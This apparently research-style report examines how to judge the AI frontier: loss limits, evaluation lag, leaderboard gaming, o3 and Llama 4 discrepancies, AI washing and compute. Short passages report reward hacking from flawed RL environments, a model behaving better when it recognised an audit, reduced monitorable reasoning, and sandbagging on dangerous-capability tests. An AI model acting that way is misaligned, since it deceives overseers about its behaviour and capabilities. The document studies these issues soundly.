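Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which he considers riskier. Anthropic trains models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each made up of tasks and rules for scoring them. A flawed scoring rule can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what people want, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

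Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four Claude models that Anthropic post-trained at the same time. The score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger and better-pretrained models therefore appeared to behave better. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He also acknowledges a concern about stronger pretraining. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

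The AI Futures Project is more supportive of the proposal, but has reservations. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes one way to cheat. A model that could never write the letter Z would assign probability zero to any token containing it. Since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, the model's loss on ordinary text would be infinite, even though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether a new tokenizer or training objective was chosen in good faith. The group thinks an independent body could fairly easily create a shared test set for all companies, which would make comparing them much easier.

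The group is more concerned that researchers would keep inventing better training methods under a limit and that these would accumulate unused. A company that broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. The most advanced techniques would be further ahead of any existing model, so even a complete list of internal models would understate how close the next advance was. The group would therefore prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well. It also thinks today's base models may already be good enough to yield a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. Even so, it would welcome the limit as a first standard that developers could improve.

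If progress at a fixed loss is about half as fast as progress overall, as Ivanov estimates, a limit that held loss constant could at most halve the speed of progress. The reduction would probably be smaller, because companies would move researchers and computing power to whatever the limit still allowed.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of general capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If Anthropic keeps releasing models during the delay, its products may temporarily come closer to its best internal model.

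### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its measurements, because that would require its private code and base models. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's loss measurements either, and those used different data. Each company tested its own models on a single set of text, so the order of models within each curve is probably correct, but no common test connects the two curves. Google has published no comparable curve, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company's internal model is the most advanced in existence.

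Anthropic's capability scores also depend partly on how it ran the tests. It used its best internal settings for Claude and publicly available settings for OpenAI's models. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by three points on Anthropic's index, while the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's public index. The different settings may explain some of that lead, although Anthropic also uses a different mix of benchmarks from Epoch AI. The comparison between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's internal models avoids this problem because all of them are Claude models. But customers who cannot reproduce Anthropic's settings may not get Fable 5.2's full score of 179.4, so the gap between the internal model and what they can use could be wider than 6.9 points.

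Each company also chose which models to show. Kaplan confirms that the internal model with the lowest loss is the most capable one Anthropic currently uses internally, so the company probably did not leave out a stronger model already in use. Kaplan's statement does not cover models still in training. OpenAI showed only one internal model. A specialised system for mathematics or cybersecurity might also look ordinary on a chart of base models.

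Both companies have committed to letting embedded evaluators, outside testers with access similar to an employee's, examine internal models directly. These testers may not be able to publish everything they learn. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say which conclusions depended on redacted material, but readers cannot judge that material for themselves. Even the people who saw it were unsure what it meant, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

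## How far published evaluations trail the models of their day

Most papers on commercially available models test a model that is already behind the best one available, and then take months to appear. This makes them a worse record of what AI on the market can do than they should be, since researchers need little more than an account to study these models. METR, by contrast, needed Anthropic's cooperation to study Anthropic's internal models.

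### An audit of 18,574 papers

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far behind the tested models are. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models, and found 112,303 candidates. DeepSeek V4 Flash, itself a language model, read the titles and abstracts and admitted 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. Of these, 12,668 tested a model that has a score on the ECI, Epoch AI's single scale of capability. For each of them,

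gap = ECI of the best model publicly available on the test date − ECI of the best model the paper tested.

The median gap was 10.45 points, and the middle half of papers had gaps of about 1 to 17 points. About one paper in six tested the best model available at the time. The median gap ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education.

This formula measures the gap against a released model, and Gringras and Salahshoor excluded papers that tested only in-house or unreleased models. They therefore measured how far papers trail the market, not the research frontier. A paper that tested the best model on sale in March 2026 would have a gap of zero, even though Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview since February.

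The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year, but not steadily. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. In 2023 the most common model in these papers was GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-4 was already available. In 2024 researchers moved to GPT-4 while the best models were improving fairly slowly. Then reasoning models arrived and scores rose much faster, but GPT-4 remained the most common model in papers until the autumn of 2025. The increase since 2024 is therefore probably due more to faster progress in AI than to any change in how researchers choose models.

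### The gap in months

The 10.45-point gap is about nine months of progress at Epoch AI's rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 21 months at the rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The faster rate suits recent papers better. At that rate, the median gap of 14.01 points for papers from 2025 onwards is about a year.

These figures are for the day of the test, but readers don't see the paper until it is published. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could examine state when the test took place, so for the rest they assumed that it happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. When they instead set the test date to the day of publication, the median gap rose to 14.84 points, or almost 13 months at the faster rate. This is roughly how far behind a typical paper's best model is when the paper comes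 out.

### What the assumed dates do to the result

The headline figure depends heavily on the 180-day assumption. An earlier test date means comparing the model with weaker competitors, which makes the gap smaller.

| Assumption | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Test on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Test 90 days before publication | 12.63 |
| Test 180 days before publication (headline figure) | 10.45 |
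| Test 270 days before publication | 7.74 |
| Test 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 scored papers that state their test date | 3.52 |

The median for the 746 papers that state their test dates is 3.52 points, or only about three months of progress at the faster rate. Errors in the guessed dates of the other papers are unlikely to explain the whole difference between this and the headline figure, because a year between test and publication is plausible for a slow journal but not for most preprints. Researchers who record their test date may also be more careful about which model they test. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers would help to separate the two explanations.

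The rule also distorts the comparison between journals and preprints. The median gap is 12.63 points for journal papers and 2.91 for arXiv papers, but the rule applies the same 180 days to both, which is probably too short for many journals and too long for many preprints. Correcting both errors would narrow the difference between the medians.

Many papers report only that they tested "ChatGPT", without giving a version. Gringras and Salahshoor count these as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, and this rule alone makes it the main model for 1,897 of the scored papers. If they assume instead that every such paper used the best OpenAI model available in ChatGPT at the time, the overall median falls to 2.21 points. That assumption is too generous, because they found 75 papers that ran tests after GPT-4o came out and named the OpenAI model behind "ChatGPT" in their full text, and 46 of those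 used a model older than GPT-4o. Leaving out every paper with an unversioned mention gives a median of 7.49 points.

The data have other weaknesses. The search found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two topics where the researchers checked, although those it missed did not seem closer to the frontier. The two human coders also agreed on each paper's main model less often than the registered plan required. The plan called for a pause then, but the researchers went on and later replaced the coders' judgement with a fixed rule. Other reasonable rules give medians between 10.45 and 14.01.

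The median stayed above zero under every assumption tested, and with either of two other capability scales in place of the ECI. The typical paper therefore trails the market, but the evidence fits a gap of three months about as well as a gap of a year.

### Older models, weaker siblings and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts. The first is that researchers test old models. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, but it was the most common main model in papers published in the first quarter of 2026. In 983 of the scored papers from 2025 and 2026, the main model was GPT-3.5 or older, though most of these papers called it only "ChatGPT". The median gap for the 983 papers was 29 points.

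The second part is that researchers test a weaker sibling of a current model. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus on the same day, but Opus scores almost seven points higher. The audit counts a sibling if it has a higher score, was available at the time of the test, and came out within 90 days of the tested model. In the 4,014 papers that tested a model with such a sibling, the median difference was 12.63 points. This is the weakest of the audit's main results. The definition guarantees a positive difference, and 2,588 of the papers involve a single pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, which excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54. On one of the alternative scales, the median is zero.

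Third, papers leave out the settings. Only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts on models capable of reasoning state whether reasoning was on. The full-text figure is more serious because abstracts have little room for such details. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools state whether the model had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 reported every setting that applied.

To illustrate how much settings could matter, the researchers apply nine downgrades to Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, reducing it from 80.8% to 9.9%. But the three downgrades based on measurements also switch to older models, and the other six are estimates from related tests. Lin and colleagues provide better evidence because they raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on computer science theorems by changing only the harness.

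### From one model to "AI"

A paper about an old model does little harm if readers know which model it was. But about 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models as a class, not about the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated this share by correcting DeepSeek's labels against 231 abstracts they had coded themselves (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The odds of such a conclusion rose about 23% with each year of publication.

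Some of these conclusions may be reasonable, since the audit does not distinguish a general claim based on ten leading models from one based on a single cheap model. Among papers in fields where the researchers expected a comparison with people, 8.9% had three problems: the best model tested was at least 12 points behind, the test used weak or unreported settings, and the abstract made a general claim without any such comparison. A looser definition, which requires the first problem and at least one of the other two, gives 36.8%.

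The audit found no good evidence that papers reporting failures used older models than papers reporting successes. Papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the frontier than those with positive ones, with an interval that includes zero. But the lag matters more for negative conclusions, because current models may succeed where older ones failed, while an old success still sets a minimum for what AI can do. Claims that AI cannot do something are therefore the ones that most need a recent test.

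### Slow publication or old choices?

Gringras and Salahshoor do not try to determine why papers lag. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, offer some evidence from 11,628 PubMed records. They calculated how old each study's newest model was when the study was published, which combines the model's age when tested with the delay before publication. The average age rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

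In randomised trials, the strongest kind of medical evidence, the median model was 21 months old at publication, compared with three months in preprints. Bin Tareaf and his colleagues argue that this gap comes more from the choice of model than from the extra time trials take. They found that 62% of randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs.

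This does not rule out slow research as a cause. A two-year trial that began with GPT-3.5 when it was current would end up in the discontinued group because it was slow. The comparison among current families includes only 22 trials. Their advice would still help in either case. Researchers could name the newest model available when they register a trial, or design the trial so that they can switch to better models as they come out.

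### Microsoft's diagnosis system, 2025 to 2026

One medical study shows what replacing the model can achieve. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, published on 30 June 2025, King and Nori announced that a Microsoft system had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The underlying paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes a test built from 304 such cases. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to a diagnosis. A separate model holds the full case file and reveals findings only on request.

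Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a harness that works with models from different companies. It makes one model play a panel of five doctors, who rank possible diagnoses, choose tests, challenge the leading theory, watch costs and check the work. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without the harness, at an estimated cost of $7,850 per case. With it, o3 scored 79.9% at $2,397 per case, and 85.5% at $7,184 in the harness's most accurate configuration.

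The choice of model made a larger difference. GPT-4o scored 49.3% without the harness, 29 points below o3. Anyone who ran this test on GPT-4o could have reported that AI misses half of hard diagnoses, when a model already on sale missed about a fifth. GPT-4o was still the most common model in papers published months later.

*Science* published the study in October 2026, and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced it on the 22nd. By then the researchers had added newer models. Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results, and that much of the improvement came from stronger models, while the harness added a further gain. The table compares the strongest model from each stage with the market.

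| Stage | Strongest model tested | Best model on the market | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement, 30 June 2025 | o3 (147.1) | o3-pro (147.5) | 0.5 |
| Revised preprint, 1 September 2025 | o3 (147.1) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 2.9 |
| *Science*, 22 October 2026 | GPT-5.5 (158.7) | GPT-6 Astra (169) | about 10 |

The last gap is approximate because the score for GPT-6 Astra comes from a later update of the index. The preprint was nearly level with the market when it appeared. Almost 16 months later, the *Science* version was about as far behind as the median paper in the audit, although GPT-5.5 was only six months old. If the researchers had published their original o3 results unchanged, the gap would have been about 22 points.

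The headline accuracy is a poor measure of progress between the two versions. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports 83% in *Science*, slightly below the 85.5% from 2025, despite the stronger models. Different cost limits or grading could explain the drop. The doctors' scores changed more. Generalists averaged 20% in the preprint, but in *Science* they scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search, so test conditions matter for people as well as for models. Specialists, who usually handle such cases, did not take part.

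Another 2026 study in *Science* was published without an update. According to M3 Global Research, Harvard researchers tested o1-preview on medical cases, including the records of 76 emergency patients, and found that it outperformed doctors. An early version of the paper dates from 2024, when o1-preview was new. By 1 May 2026, when epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarised the *Science* version for clinicians, the model was almost 20 months old and 26 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. The summary calls the model o1, the name of a later version that scores about seven points higher, and concludes that advanced language models may now give good second opinions. That conclusion is cautious and probably holds for newer models, but it generalises from one old model to what AI can do "now".

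### When an old or cheap model is the right one

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not repeat any of the experiments, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change with a better model. The model mattered a great deal in Microsoft's test. On another task, the newest model might fail in the same way as an old one, and the original paper would still be right.

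There are also good reasons to test a model that is not the best. A hospital that wants to know whether its chatbot is safe needs a study of that chatbot. Most people do not use the strongest model on sale, and the difference can be large even within one company's range. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May 2026, scores 143.6 on the ECI, about 18 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. A study of what ordinary users get from AI could therefore reasonably test a model more than a year behind the best one. Researchers may also choose an open-weight model because others can download the same version years later, whereas companies withdraw or change the models they host.

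Cost is the most common-sense defence for not using the strongest models, and it influenced the audit itself. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to classify papers with GPT-5.4 mini, already a small model, but switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash partly because it cost about 7% as much. That was sensible with 112,303 papers to classify, and they checked a sample of the results against human coders and stronger models. They had also planned to repeat the analysis with affordable models as the yardstick, which would have been fairer to researchers on small budgets, but they lacked historical prices.

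None of these defences supports a general claim about AI. A researcher who tests a cheap model because many people use it can say so in the paper's abstract, and the paper is then a good source on that model.

### A reporting checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that test existing models. Version 1.2 has 13 items.

| Subject | What authors should report |
|---|---|
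| Model | **exact version**; provider and means of access; date of the test |
| Comparison | tier of the model and why they chose it; **whether the claim concerns the frontier, models in wide use or one tier**; any human or other comparator |
| Settings | **whether reasoning was on**; reasoning effort; tools; supporting software; prompting |
| Results | sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

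The researchers want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of the three items in bold that apply to it. Reporting all three would take about two sentences. But under the checklist's separate specification, the grounds for rejection are a missing version or test date. They have not yet reconciled the two rules.

The test date should be on the short list. Authors know it, it takes a few words to report, and its absence is the main reason the audit's headline figure is so uncertain. Readers can also use it to look up which better models were on sale at the time, even if the paper doesn't mention the frontier.

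A checklist may not change much unless journals enforce it. Under existing reporting guidelines, medical AI researchers should already state the model version, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model identified it precisely enough. Disclosure also doesn't make better models affordable, so Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders pay for access and require grant holders to report what they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat the audit in the second quarter of 2028.

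## How sellers misstate what their systems can do

A product on sale shows that the research frontier is at least that advanced only if the product does what its seller claims. Some companies publish only their best results, or results from a version that customers never get. Others have passed off human work as AI.

### Choosing the best of many tests

On Chatbot Arena, a website now known simply as Arena, people submit a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B. On the usual scale,

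P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Ignoring ties, a model should win 57% of its contests against a model rated 50 points lower and just under 52% against one rated 11 points lower.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the Chatbot Arena leaderboard using records of about 2 million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. To find models that companies were testing anonymously, they collected another 5,800 contests in early 2025 and recorded how the models answered questions about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it launched Llama 4, and ten from Google. A company could see how all its variants scored, release only the best, and leave the other scores unpublished.

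Publishing only the best result raises a model's reported rating even when every variant is equally good. If a company submits five copies of a model whose true rating is 1200, chance might give them ratings of 1191, 1204, 1198, 1213 and 1194. The average is 1200, but a company that publishes only its best result will report 1213.

This bias grows with the number of copies and shrinks with the number of votes. If opponents are equally good and there are no ties, a rating has a standard error of about 347/√(number of votes), or 11 points after 1,000 votes. The highest rating among ten copies is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, and the highest among 50 is 2.25 too high.

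| Identical copies tested | Average inflation after 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 21 points | 12 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The operators' own estimate is similar. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as people cast new votes on the released model. Singh and colleagues report far larger gains from their simulation, but they give conflicting figures of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from testing ten in another.

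Most of the disagreement is about what counts as inflation. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differ in true quality, whereas the operators simulated identical ones. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each variant gets 1,000 votes, the best of 20 will score about 51 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points reflect a real difference in how much voters like the model, and the other 8 are luck.

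The 43 points are not a statistical error, as the operators say, but a competitor with only one entry doesn't get that advantage. The points also measure what Arena's voters like, which may not be what other users need. Willison was disappointed that the operators' first reply did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish the best score. The unpublished scores would also have helped outsiders judge how reliably a company makes good models.

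Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The operators replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the best of several scores exploits this random variation.

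Companies can also train their models on the questions Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators point out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model rather than people judges the answers. The experiment therefore does not show how much a company could gain on Arena itself, but it suggests that the ratings partly measure familiarity with Arena's prompts.

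An error of 10 or 20 points matters for judging the frontier mainly when people argue about which of several closely matched models is ahead. An error of that size could not make a mediocre model look like one of the best in the world, but a seller could create that impression by submitting a different model from the one on sale.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a rating of 1417 on the chat leaderboard, which put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version", but the downloadable model was a different version. A week later the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

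The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers were longer and more heavily formatted than other models' and often contained emoticons. When the operators adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference".

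Meta said it had been experimenting, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained the models on test questions, and blamed uneven performance on hosting services that were still adjusting their software. The hosting problems might explain some complaints about quality, but not why Meta had submitted a different model. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was in a position to know, but he was leaving on bad terms and had been little involved with Meta's language models for years.

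The released model was weaker than advertised, but better than 32nd place might suggest. Many models on the leaderboard were only a few points apart, and some older ones ranked above widely used Claude models. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives the released version a score of 132 on the ECI, ranking it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time. But Meta's rating came from a model that nobody could download, and anyone who relied on that rating in early April would have concluded that open-weight models had almost caught up with the best closed ones.

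### OpenAI's o3

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, it said the model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI. No other model had then solved more than about 2%. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI reported that the version on sale solved about 10%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found a similar drop on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, had tested both versions itself.

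| Test | Version announced in December 2024 | Version released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1, lower setting | 76% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, higher setting | 88% | 53% |

The settings in the two columns are not equivalent. The 53% is for medium reasoning effort, because at high effort the released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but they were probably the easier ones.

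OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December, that it was tuned for chat and other products, and that customers could not use as much computing power per question as the testers had. OpenAI also said it had trained the earlier version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which could account for part of that version's lead on the puzzles. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI attributed the differences to the company optimizing the released version more for real-world use and speed.

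The FrontierMath comparison is also imperfect, because the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290 between the two tests and OpenAI may have used better supporting software than Epoch AI did. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, which matches Epoch AI's result, and that Mark Chen said at the time that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". A careful viewer could therefore have known that a typical customer would not get 25%, though most people remembered only the higher score.

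OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the company commissioned 300 problems and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public learned of the funding only on the day OpenAI announced o3. Outsiders had no way to rule out that OpenAI had trained on the problems, though its funding and access do not show that it did.

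The same model can score very differently depending on how it is tested. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model, solved over 32% of FrontierMath when prompted to use Python, while Epoch AI measured 11% with its own software, according to the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher performance from o3-mini.

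The December figures for o3 were misleading about the product but much less so about the frontier. OpenAI had a system that could score 88% on ARC-AGI-1 using a great deal of computing power, and ARC Prize had verified the score. Someone who tested only the model released in April would have underestimated what OpenAI had achieved. The released o3 was still the strongest of the 107 models tracked when it came out, according to Epoch AI's *o3*.

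### What has changed since

Both models are long out of date, and Arena has tightened its rules since testing them. The March 2024 policy of LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, had already limited it to models the public could use, but Meta still got a rating for a customized version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force by October 2026, requires a company that wants a rating published before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

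Arena also marks a rating as preliminary if it includes votes from anonymous testing, until enough people have voted on the released model. This is stricter than its original promise, which covered only companies that tested more than ten variants at once. An earlier version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), let companies choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, for a public model being tested. The later version no longer mentions this option.

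Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* now records changes to the ratings. In May 2026 the operators found that voters in a new type of contest favoured the model on the left, and corrected for this bias. In July they recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's ratings using only votes cast from 1 July, the day after the US government lifted its restrictions on the model.

Arena did not adopt the reform Singh and colleagues considered most important, publishing the score of every variant a company tests. Companies can still test many variants privately and withdraw any of them. New votes remove the part of the winner's rating that came from luck, but the public never learns how the other variants scored.

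Epoch AI discloses FrontierMath's funding on the benchmark's page. In June 2026, it fixed errors in 42% of the problems, so neither of o3's original scores is a precise measure of mathematical ability. Epoch AI has made only 12 of the benchmark's 338 problems public. Keeping the rest private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents buyers from repeating the full test.

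### False claims to use AI

Meta and OpenAI overstated what customers would get from real and fairly advanced models. Some smaller companies sold products that used much less AI than they claimed, or none, a practice known as AI washing. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues false statements to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues false advertising.

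| Company and date of action | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have this capability | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | The claim was false | $175,000 |
| DoNotPay, September 2024 | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It had never tested whether this was true | $193,000 |
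| IntelliVision, December 2024 | It had trained its face recognition on millions of faces | It had used images of about 100,000 people | no fine |
| Presto Automation, January 2025 | Its drive-through system made human order-takers unnecessary | Most orders needed human help | no fine |
| Workado, April 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | no fine |
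| Nate, April 2025 | Its AI completed purchases on shopping sites | Almost none were automated; contractors did the work | criminal and civil charges against the founder |

The SEC's other 2024 cases include one against Rimar Capital, which raised nearly $4 million partly through false claims about an AI trading platform. Its owner and a director agreed to pay $310,000 in penalties. In January 2025 the FTC obtained $1 million from accessiBe, which had claimed that its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards.

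Most of these penalties are small, and several companies paid nothing. The SEC did not fine Presto, citing its cooperation and poor finances. More money was at stake in the case of Nate, whose founder had raised more than $42 million from investors. According to prosecutors, Nate's software completed effectively no purchases on its own.

In December 2025 the FTC withdrew an order issued against the writing tool Rytr in its 2024 campaign against deceptive AI. The case was about customers using the tool to write fake reviews, not false claims about the tool, so the withdrawal does not mean that the FTC has stopped acting on exaggerated claims.

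A working product is evidence of AI capability only if AI is responsible for the result, so Presto and Nate are the most relevant cases for judging the research frontier from products. Their customers could place an order and receive what they had asked for, even though people were doing much of the work. Anyone who concluded from this that AI could take drive-through orders or shop at any online store without help would have been wrong.

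None of the companies in the table trains the most advanced models, so their false claims are weak evidence about the research frontier. But these claims can make AI seem more widely used, and more advanced in particular industries, than it is.

### Reasons to look weaker

Companies sometimes gain by appearing less advanced than they are. Some motives for delaying a release, such as secrecy and fear of copying, are also reasons to keep quiet about a capability. If a law or an agreement between companies imposed duties on systems above a certain level of capability, a developer could avoid those duties by making its system score below that level. A company could also keep a cheaper product deliberately weak so that customers pay for a better one.

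There is good evidence that companies withhold capabilities, but they usually do it openly, as Anthropic does when Fable 5 passes a request to an older model. Microsoft was an exception when it used GPT-4 in Bing without confirming it. Arena also withholds information about capabilities, because it shares the ratings of privately tested, unreleased models only with the companies that made them. Some of those models may be better than any on the public list.

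Evidence that a leading company has deliberately reported a false low score is much harder to find, though it would be technically possible. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers can prompt or train a language model to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still scoring well on general ones. Kaplan's warning about pretraining loss also concerns what developers could do under a future limit.

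The lack of known cases of hidden abilities is only weak reassurance. Buyers and investors who lose money on an exaggerated product have a reason to complain, and the SEC and FTC exist partly to hear those complaints. Hardly anyone complains that a product turned out better than advertised, and a model whose abilities were well hidden would look like an ordinary model. For now, most developers still have a stronger incentive to look advanced than to hide what their systems can do, because they need customers and investment.

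### Which claims a buyer can check

Buyers can most easily check claims about how well a product performs a task they understand. A school considering Workado's detector could have tested it on 100 essays of known origin and found within an afternoon that it was far less than 98% accurate. The buyer has to use new examples, since the seller may have trained or tuned the product on well-known ones. The buyer also has to repeat the test occasionally, because the seller can change a model on its own servers at any time.

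Published benchmark scores are harder to check. A buyer needs the questions, the exact model and the settings, but almost all of FrontierMath's questions are private, so the buyer has to rely on an independent tester such as Epoch AI or ARC Prize. These testers could report that the released o3 scored lower than the announced one, but they had to ask OpenAI why.

When a model is open-weight, outsiders can more easily check whether the version a company tested is the one it offers. They noticed the problem with Maverick within days because they could run the downloadable version and compare its answers with those on the leaderboard. With a closed model, they can compare only the versions the company chooses to serve.

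Buyers usually can't verify claims about how a product works. Delphia's clients could not see whether its software used their data, and IntelliVision's customers could not count the faces in its training set. Even open-weight models come without their training data. Meta, for example, did not disclose the main public datasets behind Llama 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. A fast response may suggest that no person was involved, but proving this requires access to the company's records or staff, which customers, unlike investigators, cannot demand.

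## Compute, efficiency, publications and expert judgement

Some indicators of the research frontier do not depend on which AI techniques are commercially available. A company that does not release its best model still has to buy chips, and its researchers may publish papers, file patents and answer surveys.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, and correcting the model takes roughly four more.

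Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 training operations. Meta also reported using 30.8 million chip-hours, which gives an estimate of 4.4 × 10^25 if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, roughly what Meta said it achieved.

Outsiders can rarely do either calculation for a closed model. Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026 that Epoch AI's database contains 1,102 notable AI models and that their training compute has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate, 9.4 × 10^26 operations, is for GPT-6 Astra. About half of the models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

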